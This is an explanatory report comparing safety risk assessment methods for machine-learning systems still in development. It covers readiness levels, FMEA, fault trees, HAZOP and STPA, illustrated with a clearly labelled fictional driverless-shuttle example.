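# Choosing a Safety Risk Assessment Method for Machine-Learning Systems That Are Not Yet Ready for Deployment

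## Safety assessment before deployment: what is known at each stage and what must be decided

A safety risk assessment systematically judges how a system could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. In some industries, assessors can base much of that judgement on experience. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, a figure that can be calculated only because airlines operate so many flights. A system still in development has no such record. Its design may still change and, if part of it learns from data, its behaviour may change without anyone rewriting a rule. Developers must still decide whether to continue, what to change and when to let the system operate near people, and regulators may have to judge those decisions.

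### Hazard, risk and the system around the model

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The National Academies adapt this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, and *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) uses the same one. It covers both rare reactor meltdowns and much more common car crashes. No system has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which depends on the society and the setting.

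From here on, this report uses an invented example, and all its figures are fictional. A company is developing a driverless shuttle to carry workers between buildings on its own site at no more than 15 km/h. The shuttle has a forward camera and a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules. This component, the camera model, must detect pedestrians. When it detects one in the shuttle's path, ordinary software applies the brakes. The developers trained the model mostly on simulated images, with a small set of real ones from the site. The camera, model and brake controller have run together in a laboratory, but the shuttle has never driven among people.

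The hazard is a shuttle that keeps moving towards a person. A missed detection is one possible cause, but it is harmless if the shuttle is parked. How much it matters when the shuttle is moving depends on parts that don't use machine learning. Suppose the shuttle starts braking half a second after detection and then slows at 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration, which gives about 5.0 metres at 15 km/h and 2.7 metres at 10 km/h. The same model, if it reliably detects a standing person only from 4 metres away, is therefore adequate at 10 km/h but not at 15 km/h.

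Safety is therefore a property of the system, not of the model. The National Academies consider checking whether dissimilar parts combine into a safe whole a major part of verifying any complex system. They count people among those parts, since a passenger can accidentally block a sensor and a human controller can lose track of the situation. They also note that a 5 percent error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the methods used for critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is per image and the second is normally per hour of operation, but changing the units would not close a gap that large. The rest of the system has to compensate for the model's errors. For example, if the camera model cannot identify an object ahead, the vehicle can slow down and try again at closer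 range.

A learned component also lacks the kind of written specification that other engineers take for granted. According to the National Academies, its specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. An assessor can read the requirement "stop for pedestrians" but will find no written rule inside the model to compare with it.

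### Technology readiness levels

Developers describe a technology's maturity with the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale that NASA introduced in the 1980s. It began with seven levels, and a 1995 white paper extended it to nine, according to an earlier National Academies summary. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, bases the rating on what developers have already demonstrated and under what conditions. "Early" here means TRL 1 to 6, which ends with a prototype that works in a "relevant environment". The US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines a relevant environment as a test setting that simulates the most important and most demanding aspects of real use, and warns that one or a few demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough.

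NASA rates a system by its least ready part, so a single element at TRL 2 puts the whole system at TRL 2. If the parts have never worked together as a unit, the unit's rating is lower still, by an amount that senior engineers have to judge. A proven part that moves into a new architecture and a new environment drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5, at least until analysis shows that the old and new conditions are close. If the shuttle's brakes come from a proven airport vehicle, they start at TRL 5. The camera model is at TRL 4, so the shuttle is also at TRL 4.

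Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, adapted the scale to systems that learn. They kept the rule about the least ready part, added a Level 0 for theory, and stated at each level what data the developers should have. The numbers look the same on both scales, but the contents differ:

| Level | General scale | Machine-learning scale |
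|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Ideas and mathematics, often without data |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 2 | Application formulated | Proof of principle in a simulated testbed; research requirements written down |
| 3 | Critical function shown to be feasible | Prototype-quality code with tests |
| 4 | Parts work together in a laboratory | Proof of concept in a real scenario, on real data |
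| 5 | Parts work in a relevant environment | Model becomes a module of a larger application |
| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | Product-quality code; checks against changed data |
| 7 | Prototype works in the operational environment | Integration into existing production systems |
| 8 | Final system qualified by test | Final form works under expected conditions |
| 9 | System proven in use | Deployment, with monitoring |

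For the shuttle, the important difference between the two scales is at level 4. The Department of Defense accepts a stand-alone prototype that solves a synthetic full-scale problem as evidence that software has reached TRL 4. Lavin and colleagues require real-world data from the intended use at this level, even when developers can verify that their synthetic data resemble real data. The shuttle can therefore reach TRL 4 on the general scale before its camera model has produced convincing results on real images from the site, which the model must do to pass level 4 on the machine-learning scale.

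Each level on the machine-learning scale ends in a gated review, where reviewers either "graduate" the technology or hand back a list of tasks. The panel grows as the work matures. At Level 0 it is only the head of the research team, applied engineers join at Level 3, and by Level 8 all the stakeholders have a representative. A running document called the TRL Card records the assumptions, known biases in the data and corner cases for the next panel. A team may start at Level 3 or 4 with an off-the-shelf model, but it may not skip levels afterwards. It may, and often should, return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. In their example, a vision algorithm goes from Level 6 back to Level 3 because it works only with a class of camera that may not be available in production.

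They also require explicit tests of the step from simulation to reality. One of their cases, a phone app that recognises rubbish for recycling, resembles the shuttle in this respect. Real images alone could not cover the variety of rubbish, so the team generated synthetic ones, controlling the lighting, camera settings, object placement and background. It then compared the synthetic and real images with statistical tests, tested the app on several kinds of changed data, and ran the models in "shadow mode", in which a model processes live inputs but its outputs have no effect.

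The framework is a sensible checklist of what to have in hand and when, but the evidence that it improves the outcome is weak. That evidence consists of case histories from the framework's own developers, without a comparison group of teams that worked some other way. Lavin and colleagues calculate a risk score by multiplying the probability that a requirement fails by the component's "value", a whole number from 1 to 10. The score is useful for ranking engineering work, but value to the project is not the same as severity of harm. The formula also requires a probability that a team at Level 4 tends not to know.

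The Department of Defense notes that the general scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs) does not measure whether a design is valid. A shuttle could reach TRL 7 with a design that lets it hit people who step out from behind parked lorries, if nobody thought to test for that.

### What an assessor has, and what is due

What a TRL does give an assessor is a fair idea of which evidence can exist yet. The Department of Defense lists supporting documents for each level, and Lavin and colleagues list data and decisions. Put together and grouped into three stages, they come to roughly this:

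| | TRL 1–3 | TRL 4–6 | TRL 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Intended use, still speculative | Architecture and setting defined, open to change | Close to final, then fixed |
| Data | Samples or synthetic data | Real data from the intended use, often with synthetic data | Data from the operational setting; logs after release |
| Model | Experimental code, separate parts | Integrated prototype, still changing | Release candidate, then released versions |
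| Test results | Laboratory results on single properties | Laboratory tests, then tests in a relevant environment | Tests in the operational environment |
| Operating record | None | None | Trials at first; a record of real use at TRL 9 |
| Decision due | Stop, rethink the concept or continue research | Set safety requirements, redesign, hold or move up | Approve, restrict or send back |

A system's operating record is the last evidence to become available. NASA's table *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists documented mission results as the exit criterion only for TRL 9. The decision to approve a system for use comes shortly before that, and Lavin and colleagues place it at Level 8. Other major decisions come earlier. Under US law, a major defence programme cannot pass Milestone B, the gate to full-scale development, until the responsible official certifies that its technology has worked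 in a relevant environment, which corresponds to about TRL 6.

At TRL 4, then, an assessment mostly informs the design. The National Academies divide a conventional functional safety assessment into eight steps, four of which come before design and development: hazard analysis, risk assessment, developing safeguards and writing safety requirements. The usual reason for this order is that an error costs far more to correct when it is found late in a project than when it is found in the requirements.

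An extra reason with a learned component is that somebody has to choose how accurate it should be. The National Academies describe a method in which developers collect some exploratory data, train the model on growing amounts of it and plot accuracy against the amount. From that learning curve they can estimate how much data a given accuracy target would take. They then choose a target by weighing the cost of more data against the errors that remain and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design. For the shuttle, the alternatives to a better camera model might be a second sensor, a fence along the route or a top speed of 10 km/h. All of these are easy to consider while the shuttle is still on a laboratory bench, but not after the company has built ten of them and promised a timetable.

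Even a diligent early assessment can miss risks that have not yet appeared. Steimers and Schneider list low technological maturity as a source of risk because a new technology may carry risks that are still unknown or hard to assess. They suggest establishing maturity through market experience with the technology, or through hours of operation in a similar setting and the incidents reported in that time, but a new system has little of either. The National Academies identify a related problem with detectors meant to flag inputs unlike anything in training. Developers can test a detector on held-back unfamiliar objects, but the resulting error rate is valid only if those objects are representative of the unfamiliar ones the system will meet in use, and nobody can check that before deployment. A short list of hazards at TRL 4 may therefore mean either that the system is simple or that nobody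 has yet had the chance to observe its failures.

The shuttle's immaturity is a better argument for keeping warehouse workers out of the yard during trials than for a laxer safety standard. The National Academies observe that tolerable risk typically changes with the phase of development, and cite the Wright brothers, who accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today. That example applies less well to a shuttle, because the Wrights were risking their own lives, and Steimers and Schneider count voluntariness among the factors that determine how much risk is acceptable. A worker crossing the yard has not volunteered for the risk, as a test engineer on board arguably has.

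### The methods and what makes them difficult to apply

Assessors can use three kinds of method. Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Probabilistic methods estimate risk as a number, using test results, a causal model, expert judgement or a mix of these.

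Engineers developed much of safety assessment practice for systems whose behaviour was specified in advance, and it is harder to apply to learned components for three reasons. Training, or the interaction of parts, can produce behaviour that nobody specified or could have predicted from the parts alone. The data the system receives in use can differ from its training and test data. Developers also keep updating the model, so an assessment may describe an outdated version.

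## Hazard analysis that starts from failures: FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

Three long-established methods of hazard analysis begin with something going wrong. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works out what would happen if each part or step failed. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for departures from what the designers intended. Teams can apply all three to a block diagram, well before they have a finished model. Engineers disagree about whether methods developed for physical equipment suit a component that learned its behaviour from data.

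### FMEA: from a part to its effects

An FMEA is a table in which a team lists the parts of a system, the function of each part, and the ways each function can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team traces the effect, first on neighbouring parts and then on the whole system, and records the likely causes and any existing checks. It then gives three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for the severity of the effect, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. A detection score of 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN). The team works on the failure modes with the highest RPNs first and rescores each row after a change.

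For the shuttle, three rows might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Image freezes | Shuttle drives on as if the road were clear | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Camera model | Misses a person in dark clothes at dusk | Shuttle hits the person | 10 | 5 | 8 | 400 |
| Camera model | Reports a person who is not there | Shuttle brakes hard and a standing passenger stumbles | 5 | 6 | 2 | 60 |

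The missed pedestrian clearly ranks first. The other two rows tie at 60, although one could kill somebody and the other would probably cause a bruise. Because such different risks can have the same RPN, the FMEA handbook shared by the American and German car industries no longer uses it, according to the software company itemis. Instead, the handbook assigns a high, medium or low priority directly to each combination of scores.

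With a learned component, the hard step is thinking of the failure modes, since the model has no moving parts whose breakdown a team can picture. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, lists failure modes to consider. The component may not perform its function, may perform it wrongly or may perform it at the wrong time. Its inputs and outputs may come in the wrong amount, have an incorrect value, fall outside the specified range or be of the wrong type. ECSS notes that a team can write the FMEA without knowing how the developers will implement the function, but this means the analysis does not examine the model's internals. The handbook also assumes that the training phase involves no safety-relevant aspects. This is hard to accept for the shuttle, where the missed pedestrian may well result from a training set with too few images of dusk.

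### Fault trees: from an accident to its causes

Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 and Boeing later formalised them for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models can use them. The event that the analyst wants to prevent is at the top of the tree, and gates connect it to its possible causes. Any one of the causes beneath an OR gate is enough, while an AND gate requires all of them to happen together. The analyst keeps dividing causes until reaching basic events, such as the failure of a single component.

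Suppose the shuttle's developers are considering a second sensor, and the top event is that the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path. That happens if the brakes fail OR if the camera model AND the second sensor both miss the person. Per encounter, assume the camera model misses with probability 0.01, the second sensor misses with probability 0.02 and the brakes fail with probability 0.0001. The AND gate multiplies the two miss probabilities, giving 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The OR gate adds the probability of brake failure, a close approximation when the numbers are this small, giving 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0003. Without the second sensor the result would be about 0.0101, so the sensor appears to make the event more than thirty times rarer.

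The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors miss independently. If heavy rain affects both, so that the second sensor misses half of the people the camera model misses, the AND gate gives 0.005 and the probability of the top event becomes 0.0051, seventeen times the first answer. To avoid such common causes, ECSS recommends against using one learned component to compensate for the failure of another.

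A fault tree without numbers is still useful. Its minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event, and *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) describes them as the main way to answer "what can go wrong?" with a fault tree. The shuttle's tree has two minimal cut sets, brake failure alone and a simultaneous miss by both sensors. Without the second sensor, a miss by the camera model would be a cut set by itself, making the model a single point of failure.

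Drawing a fault tree can also expose confusion about what counts as failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) re-examines a published analysis of an aircraft system that uses a learned detector to spot no-entry signs during taxiing and alert the pilots. The original fault tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai separates the two because an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is available and running, which is the main concern with a learned component.

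### HAZOP: deviations from the design

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes it in four steps. People who know the system well form a team and agree on the scope. They divide the system into nodes, each with a function, and map the flows between them. At each node they combine a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less", "early" or "other than", with an attribute, such as the flow or value of data, to describe a deviation from the design. For each deviation that could be dangerous, they look for hazards, causes and remedies. The guide words stop the team from considering only the failures that come easily to mind.

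For the signal that passes from the shuttle's camera model to its brake controller, a HAZOP team might write:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No detection while a person is in the path | Parked lorry hides part of the person | Shuttle does not brake | Slow down beside parked vehicles |
| Late | Detection arrives half a second late | Crowded scene overloads the processor | Stopping distance at 15 km/h grows from 5.0 to 7.1 metres | Brake if an image takes too long to process |
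| Other than | Model places the person beside the path | Someone has knocked the camera out of line | Shuttle does not brake | Check alignment before each trip |

A review of the model's detection rate could easily overlook a late signal or a person reported in the wrong position, because the model has detected the person in both cases.

### Versions for learned components

If a learned component's failures originate in its data and training, a team can analyse the training itself. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving lorry developer Torc Robotics, proposed this in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025). They adapted process FMEA, a version of the method that car makers use to find weaknesses in manufacturing. They divide model development into eleven steps, from requesting data through training and validation to analysing feedback from use. For each step, they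 list failure modes, causes and known remedies in a template that a team can then score, with guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little". They note, for instance, that slow data collection can leave a model with training data from the wrong season, and that a validation test set derived from other data in the project can make a model look more reliable than it is.

The shuttle's developers could use the first rows before taking any photographs. If their request for site images does not specify the season and time of day, they may get only images of bright summer afternoons, and a model trained on those images may miss people at dusk.

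Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning specialists already know most of the remedies. They say specialists tend to apply them after performance has fallen short, whereas the template prompts a team to consider them in advance. They did not test whether this leads to safer models, and they listed a proof of concept as future work. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a later step for constructing the labels or rewards from which the model learns. It also replaces the traditional scoring criteria, which had proved ambiguous for model development.

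Step Zero fills a gap, because a team has no sound basis for the severity column without a system-level analysis. A mislabelled image, for example, has no severity until somebody knows what the model's output controls. The applications illustrate how a team can carry out the analysis, but they don't show that it catches hazards that other teams miss.

Qi and colleagues' method, HILLS, also examines the training process, but as one of three levels. The system level is close to an ordinary HAZOP of users, hardware and data transmission. The lifecycle level covers work such as collecting and labelling data, choosing training settings and deploying the model. The inner level covers the layers of the neural network, or blocks of layers if the network is large. A labelling mistake cannot hurt anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards. They also redefined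 some of the HAZOP guide words ("less" might mean too little water in a chemical plant, but here it means too little data) and added new ones, including "incapable", for data that nobody can fully label, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered.

Their case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle that uses cameras and an object-detection network called YOLO to find a dock and steer into it. At the system level, combining "no" with "action" led them to the hazard of an erratic trajectory, since a vehicle that does nothing drifts with the current. One cause was a loss of camera data, and one remedy was an acoustic guidance system as a second source. At the lifecycle level, they traced low accuracy to human errors in labeling the images and recommended checking the labels. The inner level was less productive. For imprecise feature extraction, their table lists too few layers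 as the cause and more layers as the remedy, which is ordinary tuning advice with no clear link to a collision with the dock.

Linking the levels remains an open problem. Qi and colleagues suggest that deviations with the same guide word at different levels may be causally related, but they concede that experts may choose different words for the same thing. They sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, but the probabilities are only illustrative. The study covers only the vehicle's perception and does not compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP, so it does not show how many of the hazards a conventional team would have missed.

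Both adaptations still search for something that has gone wrong. HAZOP in particular assumes that a problem can arise only from a deviation from the intended design. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, give reasons to think this too narrow. They classify a learned component's hazardous outputs by whether the developers could have anticipated the behaviour from validation and by whether the output was accurate. Their examples, one for each combination, come from driving and aviation:

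| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply, and leaves its lane | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem too far away, and the car drifts over it |
| Unexpected | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as training rewarded it for doing, where the rules of the air require a right turn | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

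An ordinary FMEA could cover the errors in the right-hand column. The accurate outputs are easier to miss because no component has failed. The shuttle also has this type of hazard, because a detection range of 4 metres is too short at 15 km/h even if it is what the developers specified. Zeller likewise argues in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* that an assessment of such systems must cover not only potential failures but also weaknesses in algorithms that work as designed.

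Smith and colleagues intend their categories to supplement FMEA. They think better data, training objectives and testing will deal with much of the expected behaviour, but that unexpected behaviour needs more protection at run time, such as monitors and fallback mechanisms. They did not apply the scheme to a real system and left interactions between components out of scope.

### Khlaaf's objection, and how far the reply goes

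Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems. The argument has four premises:

1. Hardware safety techniques depend on random failures. Engineers know what each part should do, and have measured how often it breaks and how long a repair takes.
2. Software fails systematically. Each failure has a definite cause that only a change in the design, the documentation or something similar can remove, so measuring random failures will not lead anyone to the flaw.
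3. Learned components are harder still. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so the rigorous development methods that give confidence in ordinary software are not enough.
4. FMEA is concerned with the failure of parts, and therefore leaves out failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

Khlaaf concludes that assessors should use system-level risk assessment, tied to a detailed description of the system's intended operating conditions.

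The usual reply is that some of these methods do not need failure rates. HAZOP has no column for them, and *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists both HAZOP and FMEA among non-probabilistic strategies for managing risk. A process FMEA looks for causes that are systematic in Khlaaf's sense. For example, a vague data request will leave the same gap in the data until someone rewrites the request. Khlaaf leaves some room for this, since the objection is to FMEA as a hardware technique, and cites a HAZOP for computer vision among the few attempts to adapt more general safety methods to AI. Khlaaf regards software FMEA as typically a tool for low-level programmable devices, but ECSS considers it valid for machine-learning models.

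Pai instead defends the use of numbers. A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same response, right or wrong, whenever it receives the same input, so its errors are indeed systematic, but the inputs arrive at random. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* in use, the model's failure probability is the sum of *p*(*x*) over the inputs it gets wrong. An analyst can then enter the model's failure in a fault tree as a basic event, which departs from the usual aviation practice of leaving software errors out.

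In the taxiing example, the fault tree allows the detector to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and needs 6 detections to confirm a sign. From this, Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in up to about 12 percent of individual images. The calculation assumes that errors in the 12 images are independent, which is unlikely when they all show the same sign against a low sun. In the extreme case where all 12 succeed or fail together, the system would miss about 12 percent of signs, roughly 600 times the allowance. The calculation also depends on the operational profile, which is the relative frequency of the situations the system will meet, and a team at TRL 4 can only guess at that.

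The reply therefore justifies the search for hazards but not the numerical estimates. A team that fills in the occurrence column of an FMEA is again estimating a rate. Khlaaf's own framework has the same problem because it ranks hazards by probability and severity but leaves open how to estimate likelihoods.

Two of Khlaaf's points are still valid. First, a careful training process can still produce a model that has learned the wrong thing, so a process FMEA is better evidence of how the team worked than of how the model behaves. Second, HAZOP does examine the flows between parts, but only one deviation at a time, so it is weak at finding harm that several parts cause together while each works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to finding that kind of harm.

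### What a team can do at TRL 2 to 4

At TRL 2 the shuttle is little more than a diagram and a statement of purpose, which is enough for a HAZOP of the main flows and an FMEA of the main functions. The data rows of the ML FMEA are most useful just before the team starts collecting images, since rewriting a request is easier than repeating a season of photography. By TRL 4 the architecture is settled enough for a fault tree. Its numbers are easier to defend as targets than as predictions. The team starts from a tolerable probability for the top event and divides it among the parts, as Pai does, to find out how good the camera model would have to be. If the model can't be made that good, the team needs a second sensor or a slower shuttle.

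Occurrence scores for the camera model are guesses at this stage, so one option is to act on severity alone. ECSS advises teams to consider remedies for any failure in its two most severe categories, which include death and temporarily disabling injury, without first asking how often it will happen.

Another is to replace each guess with a range. If the occurrence score for the missed pedestrian could be anything from 2 to 7, its RPN lies between 160 and 560. Ranges of 1 to 4 for the frozen camera and 3 to 8 for the false alarm give RPNs of 30 to 120 and 30 to 80. The missed pedestrian stays at the top whichever values in these ranges are correct, so the team can start work on it. The order of the other two is unknown. Researchers have also trained models to generate the scores automatically, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) credits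 this approach with greater consistency. More consistent scores may still be wrong for a new kind of system, because the models have few relevant past cases to learn from.

The work involved is another obstacle. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) observe in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of machine-learning products rarely adopt methods such as FMEA, and that traditional hazard analysis takes a lot of time and relies heavily on experienced safety engineers. Guide words can be useful even in a much smaller exercise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a 90-minute exercise in which people who must decide about the safety of an AI system apply words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", without automated assistance, to find objections not yet recorded. For the shuttle, "assumed" might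 be the most productive word, because the camera model's 4-metre detection range applies to a standing person and a worker may be crouching to pick up a parcel.

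## Hazard analysis that starts from control: STPA and related methods

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an analyst starts from the commands that keep a system safe and looks for ways they could be wrong, late or missing. The method is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model by Nancy Leveson of MIT. In this model, an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit that safety depends on, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. A broken part can cause that, but so can a missing requirement, a misleading signal, or two controllers who each leave the job to the other.

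A system can fail even when its parts work as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. In another example, rental cars brought Washington state's ferries to a standstill because a rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as parked cars do on a ferry.

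### STPA on the shuttle's brake command

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. The team first lists the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the shuttle these might be death or injury, damage to property, and loss of the transport service. It then lists the hazards, which must be states of the whole system that its designers can control and that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. "Brake failure" does not qualify because it is a cause of a hazard, and "shuttle in motion" does not because the shuttle has to move to be of any use. Two states that do qualify are:

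- H-1: the shuttle keeps moving towards a person in its path.
- H-2: the shuttle slows so sharply that standing passengers fall.

The handbook's rule of thumb is no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. H-1, for instance, becomes the constraint that the shuttle must stop before it reaches anyone in its path.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends control actions down to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a control algorithm for choosing its actions and a process model, which is its representation of the current state of the process. Suppose a supervisor in the site office can start and stop the shuttle by radio. The brake controller is below the supervisor in the diagram and commands the brakes. Its process model is a single variable,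 "path clear" or "path blocked", which is updated by feedback from the camera model.

Next, the team goes through each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the brake command, the results might be:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Brake controller does not command braking when a person is in the path | H-1 |
| Provided | Brake controller commands full braking when the path is clear and passengers are standing | H-2 |
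| Too early, too late or out of order | Brake controller commands braking too late to stop before reaching the person | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brake controller releases the brakes after a stop while the person is still in the path | H-1 |

Every entry must state its context, because braking is unsafe only in some circumstances. The context must be the true state of the world, not what the controller has registered. Leveson and Thomas don't allow a team to delete an entry just because a safeguard exists, so the first row stays even though the supervisor has a stop button. Each row then becomes a constraint on the controller. The last row, for example, becomes a rule that the brake controller must not release the brakes while a person is in the path.

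In the fourth step, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The controller's hardware may fail, its algorithm may be wrong, another controller may send it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match reality. The team also looks for cases where the command is right but the process does not respond properly. If ice in the yard cuts the shuttle's deceleration from 3 to 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance at 15 km/h grows from 5.0 to 10.8 metres, even if the controller brakes just as promptly.

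The case in the last row of the table leads to an accident in which every part meets its specification. Suppose the camera is at the front of the shuttle, 2 metres above the ground, and the lower edge of its view slopes down at 45 degrees. One metre ahead, it captures nothing below a height of 1 metre. A worker walks in front of the shuttle, the camera model detects her, and the shuttle stops a metre away. She then crouches to pick up a parcel. The camera model's job is to detect people in the image, and she is no longer in it, so the model correctly reports nobody. The brake controller is specified to release the brakes after two seconds without a detection, so that the shuttle does not wait forever once a pedestrian has gone. It releases them, and the shuttle drives into her.

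The mistake was to treat "nobody in view" as "path clear", which a more accurate camera model would not have fixed. The team could require a sensor at bumper height, and require the controller to hold the brakes until that sensor reports clear ground. At TRL 2, the team can make this change by adding a sentence to a document. If a requirement needs a number that nobody has worked out yet, such as the sensor's range, the handbook's practice is to write "TBD" and fill it in later.

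A HAZOP team could also have found this scenario by applying the guide word "early" to the release of the brakes, but only if the release had been on its diagram. In STPA, the question comes up for any command that lasts for some time.

### STECA, for concepts that exist only in prose

The later steps of STPA need at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Leveson and Thomas say that the most efficient time to begin is before the main design decisions. Leveson, in *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, likewise uses STPA to derive general requirements during concept development and refines them as the design progresses. But three years before the handbook, Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, wrote that STPA was intended for more mature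 designs. These positions differ less than they seem to, because STPA needs only a rough control structure, but somebody has to produce it, and at the start of a project there may be only a few pages of prose.

Fleming and Leveson's method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), derives a control structure from a concept of operations, a document that describes what a system is for, who will take part and how they will use it. For each passage, the analyst identifies the subject, whether it acts as a controller, an actuator, a controlled process or a sensor, and what it does in that role. The analyst then assembles these pieces into control loops, joins the loops into a hierarchy, and checks it for gaps or conflicts in responsibility for safety, incomplete loops, and poor coordination between controllers.

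Suppose the shuttle's concept document includes these two sentences: "The shuttle will keep to its timetable and stop for pedestrians. A supervisor can take over at any time." They contain all three problems. Keeping to the timetable may conflict with stopping for pedestrians, and the document gives neither priority. The supervisor has a control action but no specified feedback, because the document doesn't describe what the supervisor can see. And if the supervisor commands the shuttle to go while the brake controller commands it to stop, the document doesn't specify which command the shuttle should follow.

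Fleming and Leveson tried STECA on a plan for US air traffic in which aircraft would follow computed paths through space and time. They found that air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and keep each aircraft on its assigned path, which is dangerous if the path leads to a conflict. They therefore required that separation take precedence in procedures, algorithms and displays. They also found that aircraft could receive paths from both air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers, and suggested that dispatchers stop negotiating once a flight is active. An earlier preliminary hazard analysis of the same plan had listed causes such as "human error" and offered "extensive testing" as a remedy for software errors. STECA's results are more useful to a designer. But the method's developers chose which extracts to compare, so the comparison is better evidence that STECA's results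 are detailed than that they are complete.

### FRAM, for variation in everyday work

In the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, the analyst lists the functions that make up everyday work and describes each by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control. The analyst then considers how each function's output normally varies and whether variations in linked functions could reinforce one another. FRAM does not require any controller to have done something unsafe.

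At 10 km/h, the shuttle needs 2.7 metres to stop, and its camera model detects a standing person from 4 metres. Suppose a hurried cleaner leaves the lens smeared, which cuts the detection range to 3 metres. Worn tyres reduce the deceleration from 3 to 2.5 metres per second squared, and a crowded scene adds a tenth of a second to image processing. With any one or two of these variations, the shuttle can still stop in time. With all three, it needs 3.2 metres to stop but detects the person from only 3 metres, even though the cleaner, the mechanic and the software engineer each kept their own part well within the usual range.

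FRAM starts from an account of how people actually do the work, which analysts normally get from interviews and observation. Most of that account does not exist for a shuttle that has never carried anyone, but people already use the yard. The team can watch where drivers park their lorries and where workers cut across long before the shuttle leaves the laboratory.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, chose STPA, STECA and FRAM to study an AI coding agent used inside the company that developed it. They wanted methods that suited hazards arising from interactions and that each covered something different: the intended control structure, the gaps in published safety policies, and gradual change in daily practice. They rejected quantitative modelling because there is no agreed way to break loss of control over an AI system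 into steps, no historical record of catastrophic cases, and no mature test of a model's propensity to cause one. They also rejected fault trees because they depend on component failures and a clear triggering event, FMEA because it considers components individually, and HAZOP because it assumes well-defined process nodes with a clear design intent.

These arguments are based on how the methods work, not on trying them on the coding agent, and some apply less well to other systems. For example, HAZOP is still a reasonable choice for a shuttle with a camera, a brake controller and a fixed route, because its nodes are well defined and its design intent is clear.

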